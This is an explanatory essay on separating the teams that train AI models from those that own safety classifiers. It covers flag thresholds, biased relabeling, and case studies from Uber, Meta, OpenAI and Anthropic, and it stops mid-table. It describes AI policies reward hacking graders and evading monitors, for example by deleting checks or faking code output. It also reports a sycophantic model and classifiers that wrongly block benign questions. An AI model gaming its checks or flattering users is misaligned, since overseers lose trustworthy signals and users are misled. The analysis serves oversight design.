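# Separation of duties between teams shipping AI policies and teams owning safety detectors

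## What a safety detector does and why two teams can disagree about it

Separation of duties is a rule from accounting that no one person should control every step of a process they could abuse or get wrong. At a company that builds AI systems, one team trains and releases a system, and the company judges that team on the system's use, revenue or launch date. A safety detector is separate software that marks some of the system's outputs as violations. People who control both the system and the detector can reduce the number of violations marked by making the system safer or by making the detector more lenient, and no one can tell from the number alone which they did. Separation of duties therefore gives control of the detector to a different team.

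### An assistant and its detector

Suppose a company offers the public a general-purpose assistant, a trained AI system that chooses what to write in reply to a request. Engineers call such a system a policy, which here never means a written rule. The shipping team trains and releases the policy. A detector runs alongside it. In this case, the detector is a classifier, a smaller AI model that takes a request and its reply and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the exchange is to be a violation.

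Suppose the company worries about biological weapons. A nurse asks what a high white cell count means, a student asks how botulinum toxin blocks a nerve, and a third person asks for help growing a dangerous pathogen in quantity. The detector returns scores of 0.02, 0.40 and 0.97, respectively. If the assistant withholds any answer that scores above a threshold of 0.5, only the third person is refused. At a threshold of 0.3, the student would be refused too. The flag rate is the share of all outputs that score above the threshold.

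The detector learns to score exchanges by training on labeled cases, which are exchanges that reviewers have marked "violation" or "harmless". The reviewers, who may be people or automated systems, apply labeling rules that define a violation in writing. Some companies call these rules the classifier's constitution. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses this term for the rules behind the detector that guards Claude Fable 5, one of the company's most capable models. The labels, training and threshold together determine the boundary between what the detector flags and what it lets through. The detector owners are the people responsible for this boundary.

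Engineers sometimes choose the threshold by working backward from a flag rate they consider acceptable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of several Anthropic detectors so that each would flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chats. They had a legitimate reason to limit flags, writing that a refusal rate of 0.38% on real traffic had made an earlier system hard to deploy. A falling flag rate can also mean a better detector. Their final system flagged 0.05% and held up better against attackers than anything else they tested.

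### Blocking a reply and training the policy

A company can use the same detector in two different ways. One is to block outputs while people are using the assistant, which doesn't change the policy itself. On Fable 5, a flag from the biology classifier sends the request to a less capable model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately makes its cybersecurity classifiers flag some requests that are probably benign. This "safety margin" means that fewer harmful requests get through.

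The other use is to supply a penalty during training. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes several replies to each prompt, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes replies like the higher-rated ones more likely. The Qwen Team at Alibaba tried this with one of its own detectors in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). A reply scored 1 if the detector judged both it and the reasoning behind it safe, and 0 otherwise. Because refusing is an easy way to avoid a flag, the resulting model refused more than 95% of the test requests, up from 13% or less. About one in ten of those requests was harmless, so the model refused some harmless requests too. When the team added a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusals, the refusal rate fell to between 5% and 6%.

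Refusing everything is at least easy to notice. The less obvious way to avoid a flag is to produce harm that the detector does not recognize, and a simple form of the training objective makes the reason plain:

reward = U − λD

Here U is how much the user likes the reply, D is 1 if the detector flags it and 0 if not, and λ is the size of the penalty. The formula doesn't include actual harm, so a harmful reply with D = 0 keeps its full U, just as a harmless one would. Training therefore removes the harm that the detector flags, but nothing in the formula pushes it to remove the rest. If the user prefers an unflagged harmful reply, training makes that reply more likely. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the policy having any notion of a detector.

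How far a policy drifts this way depends on details of the reward. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, trained two small language models against a commercial safety detector called Jev and used a different detector to count the harmful replies that Jev confidently passed. When the reward was Jev's probability, such replies became rarer in all 11 runs. In the main run, they fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of replies to harmful prompts. The harm that Jev caught mostly fell faster, so the harm it passed made up a larger share of what remained. When the reward was only Jev's yes-or-no verdict, the passed harm grew by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs that used it. A standard benchmark of harmful compliance still improved in those two runs, so a team watching only the benchmark would have missed the increase.

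These percentages are probably too high. In a sample of replies that Jev had passed and the counting detector had flagged, human annotators confirmed only 13.3% as harmful, and the trends themselves depend on automated judges. The mechanism still makes a labeling error more serious. At run time, a gap in the boundary lets through the replies that fall into it, and in training it also shapes what the policy writes afterward.

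### How "harmful" changes meaning while the word stays put

The company's published rules may say for years that the assistant does not help with harmful biology, but that does little to settle which requests are harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an openly available detector, points out that a category such as cyber abuse or self-harm contains both harmful and legitimate requests, so naming the category does not separate the two. HaloGuard's rules therefore state what to allow in each category, such as journalism or support for victims, as well as what to block.

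Even detailed rules don't fully determine what a detector flags. The Qwen Team found that doubling the ratio of safe to unsafe training examples, from 1:1 to 2:1, made its detector pass some borderline cases it had previously flagged, though the definition of "unsafe" had not changed. The team then deliberately trained stricter and looser versions of the detector and applied the label "controversial" to cases where their verdicts differed.

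Developers can deliberately move a detector's boundary in either direction, so what counts as harmful in practice depends on which version is running. In June 2026 Anthropic retrained a cybersecurity classifier to stop a reported bypass, and the new version flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. In August Anthropic rewrote the rules of its biology classifier to exempt benign uses and retrained it on new data generated from those rules. The classifier then stopped flagging many health questions it had previously flagged.

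Suppose the old detector flags the student's question about botulinum toxin and its proposed replacement does not. The old detector may have produced a false positive, meaning it flagged a harmless output, or the new one may have missed a real violation. The disagreement is equally consistent with both explanations, so deciding between them requires a judgment from outside both detectors.

Agreement between detectors is weak evidence too that they are right. Lee and colleagues compared two versions of the detector Jev and found that they gave the same verdict on 98% to 99% of items. Both versions had nearly the same weakness. In one human-labeled test with 267 harmful replies, the older version confidently passed 30 and the newer one 29. Llama Guard 3, a detector from another developer, confidently missed 15 of the 30 that the older Jev passed. If the two detectors' errors were unrelated,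 they would have had about 3 in common.

Human judgment is the natural tiebreaker, but people often disagree too. The two annotators in that study worked from shared guidelines and reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.21, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed most about replies that one detector passed and the other flagged. So when the shipping team says a flag is wrong and the detector owners say it is right, both may be sincere and competent. These are also the cases where a team's preference for one answer can most easily influence its judgment.

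### What a flag costs each team

The shipping team's objections are often valid, as an example with invented but plausible numbers shows. Suppose the assistant handles a million exchanges a day, of which 100 are real violations. The detector flags 90 of those and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless exchanges, or about 1,000 more, for a total flag rate of 0.109%. Because violations are so rare, roughly eleven in twelve flags are false positives, even though the detector is right about 99.9% of harmless exchanges. Most user complaints about flags would therefore be justified.

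Detectors also wrongly flag questions from experts. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, reported that an earlier generation of detectors wrongly flagged 1.5% of general chemistry questions and 26% of graduate-level ones. Larger detectors generally did better, which suggests that the smaller ones had trouble following the science. A chemist whose question is wrongly flagged has good reason to object and may switch to a competitor.

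For the shipping team, a false positive means a lost answer, an annoyed customer and sometimes bad press. In June 2026 Anthropic apologized for restrictions on Fable 5 that at first applied without notice to users. The company estimated that they affected about 0.03% of traffic. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers, and that it was working to reduce them "as fast as possible". A correct flag also benefits the shipping team, since it may prevent a disaster that would ruin the product, but quarterly figures don't include prevented disasters.

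The detector owners have nearly the opposite incentives. They are held responsible when a violation gets through and later comes to light, while a thousand nurses and students irritated by false flags are mostly someone else's problem. Owners who never heard from those users would be tempted to flag far too much. Heavy flagging is sometimes deliberate, though. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it thought misuse could be catastrophic, even though it expected to frustrate legitimate users. But the detector owners' incentives can bias decisions as much as the shipping team's can, so moving a decision from one team to the other does not make it neutral.

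The disagreement is lopsided because false positives are more visible than missed violations. The 1,000 people who were wrongly flagged know within seconds, and some of them complain. The ten people whose violations got through got what they wanted, so they don't report the error. A missed violation may come to light when an outside researcher reports it, as Amazon's researchers did with the bypass that Anthropic closed in June, or after someone has been harmed, or it may never come to light. A manager who relies on complaints will therefore see many reasons to loosen the detector and hardly any to tighten it. Relabeling means changing the recorded judgment on a case before retraining, usually from "violation" to "harmless". It addresses those complaints whether or not the new label is right.

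### The rule from accounting

Accounting has a standard remedy for this problem, which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal government's auditor, sets out in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). GAO tells managers to have different people authorize transactions, record them, review them and handle the assets involved. *Segregation of Duties* (2019), a guide for small local governments from the Office of the Washington State Auditor, gives the example of a four-person cash office. One employee takes customers' payments to the bank but cannot alter the books. A second keeps the books but never handles the payments, a third checks that each deposit arrived in full and on time, and a fourth can move money between accounts.

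The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control over Financial Reporting* (2019) says separating duties works because two people are less likely to collude than one is to misbehave alone, and because two people are less likely to make the same mistake. The protection against honest mistakes deserves more weight here than it usually gets, since many of the shipping team's objections are sound. Fraud still matters, though, and a book chapter published by O'Reilly describes the aim as making sure that nobody can both commit a fraud and conceal it. A shipping team in charge of the labels could do something similar by releasing a policy that produces violations and then removing those violations from the record.

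Carried over to the assistant, the four duties fall out roughly as follows, leaving aside the finer division of particular decisions.

| Duty | In the cash office | With a policy and its detector |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the asset | Takes payments to the bank | The shipping team trains and runs the policy |
| Recording | Keeps the books | The detector owners label cases and train the detector |
| Authorizing | Approves transfers | Someone outside the shipping team approves changes to the boundary |
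| Reconciling | Checks the deposit against the bank's receipt | A reviewer with no stake in the launch checks labels against independent judgments |

The comparison is weakest in the last row. A bank's receipt settles whether a deposit is complete, but no equivalent record settles whether a question about botulinum toxin was harmful. Accounting also involves judgments like this, such as estimates of how many loans will go bad, where a range of answers is acceptable. The Center for Audit Quality acknowledges that controls cannot remove judgment from such estimates but says they can govern how people make them. For a detector, that process includes who may change a label, what evidence they need, and who reviews the change afterward.

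Separation of duties has limits even where the asset is cash. GAO warns that separation cannot fully prevent managers from overriding a control, because employees can act together, and it asks organizations with too few staff to separate duties to find other safeguards. An AI company has this staffing problem if the same three engineers train the assistant and label its violations. The Office of the Washington State Auditor suggests that small governments borrow a reviewer, for instance by trading oversight with a neighboring town. It considers a reviewer independent if they have no access to the cash, and so can report a missing deposit without being suspected of taking it.

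## How pressure to lower the flag rate reaches the labels

Labels can shift toward "harmless" even if nobody on the shipping team edits them. A corrected label reaches the detector through a series of ordinary decisions, and a deadline can slightly bias each one. In an invented example, an assistant has produced 1,000,000 outputs, of which 2,000 are real violations. The detector catches 1,800 of those and wrongly flags 9,980 harmless outputs, for a flag rate of 1.18%. The launch is three weeks away, and management wants the rate below 0.4%. Everyone involved is honest, and most complaints about wrong flags are correct.

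### From a launch date to a label

Reviewers can't read all 11,780 flags in three weeks, so someone has to choose which ones they see. It makes sense to choose the flags that cause the most trouble, which are the ones that a user or the shipping team disputes. The queue then fills with cases that somebody wants cleared. The shipping team can also resubmit a case with new arguments after reviewers uphold the flag, but nobody appeals when reviewers remove one. If a reviewer wrongly clears a real violation 5% of the time and each review is independent, three reviews raise the chance of a wrong clearance to 14%.

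The engineers who know the product best often work on the shipping team, and borrowing two of them as reviewers for a week is quicker than training outsiders. Even with outside reviewers, the company still has to decide how to combine their judgments. In the study by Lee and colleagues, 13.3% of the questionable replies that the detector Jev passed counted as harmful. That figure would be 33.3% if a reply counted when either of the two annotators thought it harmful, and zero if both had to agree. A team that needs fewer flags can defend requiring agreement as protection against one overzealous reviewer.

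The choice of an AI reviewer works similarly. Among harmless replies where Jev was unsure, the small model gpt-4o-mini wrongly flagged 58.1% and the newer gpt-5.6-sol 25.8%. These rates favor switching to the newer model, but they don't measure how much harm it misses. Of ten replies that Jev had confidently passed and humans had labeled harmful, gpt-5.6-sol caught one.

Rewording the labeling rules can change thousands of labels at once. Suppose the rules forbid replies that "help someone grow a dangerous pathogen". After complaints from biology students, the company narrows this to replies that "give step-by-step instructions". The new wording allows the replies the students wanted, but it also allows a reply that supplies one missing detail to a person who already has the rest. A reviewer following the new rule will mark that reply harmless.

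The wording of a labeling question can matter a great deal. Annotators of PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of paired replies, marked the safer reply in each pair. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that an AI filter judged 82.2% of those "safer" replies unsafe. The annotators answered the question they were given, but a developer who read "safer" as "safe" would train on tens of thousands of wrong labels.

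Engineers also decide which corrections enter the training data. This retraining is meant to remove false positives, so they load the "harmless" corrections first. Upheld flags may wait for a second opinion and miss the cutoff. Dropping cases where reviewers disagreed is a reasonable way to keep the data clean, but it also removes the hard cases near the boundary. Cleaning can remove most of a dataset. The filter in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* kept 10,931 of 92,840 pairs from two collections.

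A team can change the threshold without judging any particular case. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, note that a company can tolerate stopping or escalating only a small fraction of harmless traffic, and they treat the threshold as a setting to tune to human review capacity. This is sound engineering as long as the labels used in the calculation are right.

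Wrong labels can do more damage when they are used to set the threshold than when they are used in training. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, trained a model to recognize dense breast tissue in mammograms. In one manufacturer's images, they changed the label from dense to not dense for 30% of the patients in one density category. They then set the threshold so that the model would wrongly mark 10% of the non-dense images in a separate validation set. The model detected 89.8% of the dense images from the most common manufacturer when the validation labels were correct, but only 51.8% when the validation set had the same kind of mislabeling. The mislabeled dense images counted as false positives when the model detected them, so staying within the 10% limit required a higher threshold. The true false positive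 rate for that manufacturer fell from 9.6% to 1.2%, so a team tracking only false positives would have thought the model had improved.

Finally, someone maintains the test set, the labeled cases the company uses to measure each new detector. Updating it to match the current rules is routine. Once it includes relabeled cases, though, the new detector counts as correct for not flagging them, and the old one counts as wrong for having flagged them. Stanley and colleagues could see the fall to 51.8% because they kept the correct labels for their final test.

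### Why the corrections run in one direction

A reviewer who looks at a flag can uphold it, which leaves the label as "violation", or clear it, which changes the label to "harmless". Corrections can therefore only lower the number of recorded violations, however careful the reviewer is. To change a label from "harmless" to "violation", someone would have to look at outputs that the detector let through, and those never enter the review queue.

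Medical researchers call the resulting distortion verification bias, which Begg and Greenes described in 1983. The blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) is a standard example. Doctors recommend a biopsy, which settles whether a man has prostate cancer, only when his PSA is above a cutoff such as 4 ng/ml. This leaves little information about how many men below the cutoff have cancer, as *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* points out. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of methods, reports that leaving out the unchecked patients overstates sensitivity, the share of real cases that the test catches, and understates specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears.

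The detector in the example has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. A team that reviews only flagged outputs will see the 1,800 violations the detector caught and none that it missed, so it will calculate a sensitivity of 100%. Every harmless output it reviews was wrongly flagged, so it will calculate a specificity of zero. Both errors make flagging fewer outputs look justified, since the detector seems to miss no violations and to be wrong about every harmless output.

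Statistical corrections for verification bias exist, but *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias* found them inadequate when a test misses few cases. That applies here, because only about one in 4,900 unflagged outputs is a missed violation. It is therefore hard to avoid checking some unflagged outputs directly.

Reviewing only disagreements, such as cases where an old and a new detector differ, doesn't solve the problem. Medical researchers have tried the equivalent, called discrepancy analysis, in which a third test decides when two imperfect tests disagree about a patient. If both tests are wrong about the same patient, they agree, so the third test isn't run and the error is missed. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts typically advise against discrepancy analysis because its accuracy estimates are biased.

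In machine learning this is called the selective labels problem, which Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized in 2017, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). They studied human decisions that determine which outcomes are observed. A judge setting bail, for example, learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the defendant is released. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the general difficulty as evaluating a new system on data collected under the old one.

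The problem compounds with a detector because each version selects the cases people will use to correct the next one. Suppose reviewers mistakenly clear most violations of one kind and the retrained detector stops flagging them. Later reviewers will then see few such cases, so nothing prompts them to revisit the mistake. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a harder version of this problem, in which the population also changes in response to the model, as a policy does when it is trained against a detector.

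### The example worked through

Suppose first that the review goes well. Reviewers clear the 9,980 false positives and uphold all 1,800 real violations. The retrained detector produces only 2,000 false positives, so the flag rate falls to 0.38% and the launch can go ahead. Users are much better off, and the detector still misses 200 violations.

Now suppose that reviewers under pressure clear the same false positives and also 540 real violations, all of one kind, X. They might clear them because the narrower wording about step-by-step instructions covers X, or because X draws many complaints. X occurs 667 times in the million outputs, and the old detector caught 600 of them. After retraining on these labels, the detector catches only 10% of X. The flag rate drops to 0.33%, and missed violations rise from 200 to 733.

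The company then trains the policy with the detector's flags as a penalty. Under the simple reward given earlier, U − λD, the relabeling cuts the average penalty for an X reply from 0.9λ to 0.1λ. Training now favors X over a harmless reply if users like X better by about 0.1λ, instead of the earlier 0.9λ or so. Suppose X then rises to 5,000 outputs in a million. The detector catches 500 of them and misses 4,500. It also misses 133 violations of other kinds, for a total of 4,633 missed violations.

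| Situation | Real violations | Caught | Missed | False positives | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 | 9,980 | 1.18% |
| After honest correction | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 | 0.38% |
| After correction under pressure | 2,000 | 1,267 | 733 | 2,000 | 0.33% |
| After the policy adapts | 6,333 | 1,700 | 4,633 | 2,000 | 0.37% |

Management sees a flag rate of 0.38% in one history and 0.37% in the other, but the second has 23 times as many missed violations. Checking the quality of the flags wouldn't distinguish the two, since real violations make up 47% of the flags after honest correction and 46% after the policy adapts.

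Spot-checking the corrections helps less than one might expect. Let V be the number of real violations among the reviewed flags, F the number of false positives, and e the share of real violations that reviewers wrongly clear. If they clear every false positive, the share of real violations among the "harmless" corrections is

share = eV / (eV + F)

With V = 1,800 and F = 9,980, if reviewers wrongly clear 5% of the real violations they see, 90 of the 10,070 corrections are wrong, or 0.9%. If they wrongly clear 30%, 540 of 10,520 are wrong, or 5.1%. Even then, about 95 of every 100 corrections are right, so a manager who samples a few dozen will probably be satisfied. The share of wrong corrections is small because a poor detector produces so many false flags for reviewers to clear correctly, and it grows as the detector improves. With F at 2,000, the same 30% error would make 21% of the next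 round's corrections wrong.

### Scattered errors and concentrated ones

The 540 wrong clearances are 30% of all the violations the detector caught and 90% of the caught violations of kind X. If the same number of mistakes were spread evenly across every kind of violation, they would be only 30% of the caught violations of each kind.

If reviewers clear 30% of each kind of flagged case, 70% of the flagged X cases are still labeled "violation". A detector that learns to match those labels will give X a score near 0.7, which is above a threshold of 0.5. If reviewers clear 90% of X and nothing else, the score for X falls to about 0.1, and the detector no longer flags it.

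Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that random label flips preserve the expected ranking of classifiers when every label flips with the same probability η, below one half. A classifier with a true error rate of r then has an expected measured error of η + (1 − 2η)r, which increases with r. This result assumes that labels flip in both directions, but relabeling under pressure only changes them to "harmless". Even if the relabeled violations are scattered, a detector trained on these labels gives real violations lower scores, so a threshold of 0.8 would let them through.

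*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) found the same tolerance in an experiment. Networks learned to read handwritten digits from data with 20 noisy labels for every clean one, even when the noise favored particular wrong answers, as long as the correct label stayed the most common by at least a small margin.

Where the errors go also matters at lower error rates. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) corrupted 20% of the labels in a task of sorting texts into twelve topics. Scattered errors lowered a language model's accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while replacing each corrupted label with the most easily confused topic lowered it by 7.4. Each figure comes from a single run. At 40% corruption, a simpler classifier lost 19.5 points with scattered errors and 35.1 with the easily confused topics.

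The mammogram study comes closer to relabeling under pressure because Stanley and colleagues changed labels in one direction only. When they mislabeled images from the least common manufacturer at a 30% rate, detection for that manufacturer fell from 92.3% to 75.0%, even when they used correct labels to set the threshold. When they applied the same rate to a random third of the dataset, detection in that third fell only from 91.6% to 91.0%. Based on the dataset's image counts, the first experiment had roughly 700 wrong labels and the second had more than 8,000. The model could learn a separate, wrong rule for one manufacturer because it could distinguish the manufacturers' images perfectly, but it had no way to distinguish a random third of the images from the rest.

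This also makes the digit experiment less reassuring. In the affected density category, 70% of the labels were still correct, but detection fell because the other manufacturers' images largely determined the common threshold. If the detector can recognize X as a distinct kind of output, detection of X can fall even when the label error rate is below 90%.

Deadline pressure tends to concentrate labeling errors in particular kinds of cases, because complaints cluster around topics and one edit to the rules affects every case of the same kind. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes labeling errors in practice as often systematic and ambiguous rather than purely random.

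### Do policies find the gap?

The increase from 667 to 5,000 cases of X was an assumption. Evidence about how much policies actually change comes mostly from mathematics and coding, where researchers know the right answer and can count the wrong answers a faulty grader accepts. A grader is whatever scores the policy's outputs in training, so a detector that supplies a penalty is a grader.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment much like the example. The policy solved number puzzles by writing code and a test of that code. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, or by deleting the check that it had used each number once. A monitor flagged every fake test but no deleted checks. Penalizing flagged outputs eliminated the fake tests, but deleted checks rose from 1.6% of outputs to about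 26%, with similar results at every penalty size tested. Anyone relying on the monitor could have concluded that the policy had stopped cheating.

That is a sixteenfold rise, compared with a sevenfold rise for X. But successful cheating earned full marks on the puzzle, and earlier training had already taught the policy to cheat occasionally. The damage also depended on penalizing the policy for outputs the monitor flagged. When Ward and colleagues instead used the flags to confine what the policy learned from those outputs to a separate set of parameters, removing those parameters brought cheating of all kinds close to zero.

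In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic grader errors by training policies on arithmetic and planting faults in an otherwise perfect grader. Moderate random errors slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. When the grader accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the policy's performance stuck at a middling level. When it accepted any answer containing "python", performance collapsed because the policy learned to write code and make up the code's output. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report that the share of correct answers in that case fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

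The starting error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. One grader accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one. When Egashira and colleagues halved the accepted range by allowing errors in only one direction, the grader made fewer mistakes at first, but the trained policy ended up worse. Wrongly rejecting good answers usually did less harm than accepting bad ones. When a grader rejected everything in English, one policy learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. In training, then, a detector's missed violations are generally more serious than its false positives, though a team counting complaints would judge them the other way around.

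Other work confirms that policies tolerate random errors fairly well. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) takes the share of good answers that a grader accepts and subtracts the share of bad answers it accepts. It finds that as long as this difference is positive, random errors mainly change how fast the policy learns. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, reversing the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered a model's final mathematics score only from 75.85% to 72.02%. A different model, however, collapsed at 30%.

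A gap in the grader matters only if the policy produces outputs that the grader wrongly accepts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied how often a policy already showed each unwanted behavior by how often the grader accepted it. In all 12 of their main runs where the policy exploited a flaw, the behavior with the highest product came first. The relabeling in the example raises the acceptance of X from 10% to 90%, which makes this product nine times larger before the policy changes. However, Lyu and colleagues had to plant the behaviors in the policy first, and in control runs without planting, nothing happened within 300 training steps. If X is rare enough, it may stay rare, though training prompts that dwell on risky topics would make it more common.

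Exploitation can also start late. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave graders a known bias, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves. The policy exploited the bias in six of eight training runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It started sooner when the favored feature already tended to accompany good answers. A kind of violation that users find helpful might behave the same way, and a short trial before launch could easily miss it.

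A better grader reduces the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies against a weak and a strong AI grader that scored answers against a list of criteria. The strong grader was wrong about 15% to 21% of the medical criteria it newly marked as satisfied during training, and this share did not grow. Gupta and Joshi report that the share grew from 39% to 65% with the weak grader.

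The evidence for safety detectors themselves is thinner and more mixed. Harm that Jev passed grew under its yes-or-no reward but not under its probability reward. Lee and colleagues found that it grew by 5.2 and 6.7 percentage points in the two runs on medical and mental-health prompts, and by little more than 1 point on the rest. However, when a second detector was used to count harm, the change on the health prompts was not significant.

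Lee and colleagues also trained a policy against WildGuard, an openly available detector, and used two other detectors to count harmful replies. By one detector's count, harmful replies that WildGuard confidently passed rose from 0.95% to 2.01% of replies to harmful prompts in one of two runs. Most of the replies behind the increase opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. The other detector flagged only 18 of 310 such replies as unsafe, and no human checked them.

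Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and most tasks were mathematical, so the size of these effects may not carry over to a commercial assistant. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives a broader result, showing mathematically that what a company observes during such training is in general not enough to reveal the bad outputs its grader accepts. In their experiments, separate audits of even some of the outputs gave enough information to reduce those errors while raising the share of correct answers.

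## Four cases in which a company changed a detector or overrode a warning

No company has published the full record of a relabeling decision made under deadline pressure, but four public cases are similar enough to show where companies intervened. Some companies changed the rules or the threshold, while others left the warning alone and changed what happened after it.

### Uber delays its own alarm

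On March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in a 2019 report. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It discarded the record of her movement each time the classification changed, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact.

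Uber had programmed the car to hold back hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, while the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the human operator took over. Uber called this "action suppression". The NTSB reported that Uber added it out of concern that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. When the second ended, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg. Uber had designed it to sound an alert and slow down gradually in that situation. Uber had also switched off Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that braking on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three.

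The engineers' wish for fewer false alarms is therefore on record, but a commercial motive is less certain. Business Insider reported in 2018, citing company insiders, that managers wanted a smoother ride for a demonstration to Uber's new chief executive, but the NTSB did not trace the delay to that demonstration. The agency named the operator's inattention to the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. The division had no dedicated safety manager. The number of false alarms the delay prevented, and the number of real hazards it ignored before the crash, never became public. Uber removed the delay afterward and left Volvo's braking on.

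No test of the detector's accuracy would have revealed Uber's delay, because the delay did not change the detector's outputs. An audit that covers only labels and thresholds would miss this kind of change.

### Meta raises its threshold in public

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would remove fewer posts from Facebook and Instagram. In *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*, its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote that automated systems would need much higher confidence before taking a post down. They would keep searching for serious violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud, but Meta would wait for users to report milder ones. Kaplan explained that Meta was removing too many posts by mistake. It had removed millions of items a day in December 2024 and thought that one or two in every ten removals might be wrong.

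Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg conceded that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" as a result. He also described the recent US elections as a cultural tipping point toward free speech. The view that Meta moved its threshold to please the incoming administration is common, but it is an inference.

Unlike most owners of detectors, Meta estimates prevalence, the share of content views that go to violating posts. Reviewers label a sample of what people saw, including posts that no detector flagged. For the first quarter of 2025, Meta reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half from the previous quarter. Prevalence stayed roughly level in most categories, but on Facebook, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the rise in violent and graphic content partly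 to its work on reducing mistakes.

These figures suggest a real tradeoff with a modest visible downside, but the way Meta measured violations was also changing. Meta narrowed its written rules on hateful conduct on the day of the January announcement, so posts that the new rules allow no longer count as violations. Later in 2025, Meta reported higher prevalence in several categories and attributed most of the rise to changes in how it trained reviewers, which affected how they labeled the sample. Meta has not published the thresholds or a count of posts that broke the old rules but got through under the new settings. Without them, outsiders can't separate the effect of the higher threshold from that of the narrower rules.

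### OpenAI overrules its testers

In OpenAI's April 2025 case, the warning came from people, and no classifier was involved. On April 25 the company finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

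Part of the cause was a reward OpenAI had added in training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI concluded that this had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before release, the automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the good results against the testers' unease. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call".

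By its own account, OpenAI gave favorable user tests more weight than the testers' views. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that people given the update had also been more likely to return to ChatGPT daily, which suggests how commercial interest may have influenced the decision. OpenAI has not published the size of the user test or the testers' reports, or said who made the decision.

Afterward OpenAI said it would treat behavioral problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch even when the evidence was qualitative. It also promised tests for sycophancy, more weight for hands-on checks and an optional trial phase for users. The promise about evidence matters most here because any new kind of harm starts out without a benchmark, and if only numbers could block a launch, every such harm would get through the first time.

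### Fable 5 launches with a detector that is too broad on purpose

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Flagged requests went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, in what the company calls a fallback. On earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It widened the block for Fable 5 because it feared that well-resourced attackers could use the model for dangerous research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 judged that the model could significantly help such attackers if it had no safeguards.

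Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release Fable safely "as soon as we could, even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". It promised the same day to narrow the safeguards and estimated that they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

The average did not show the heavy concentration in a few subjects. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned, undated user test, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5 through Anthropic's coding tool. The safeguards blocked 43, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

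| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
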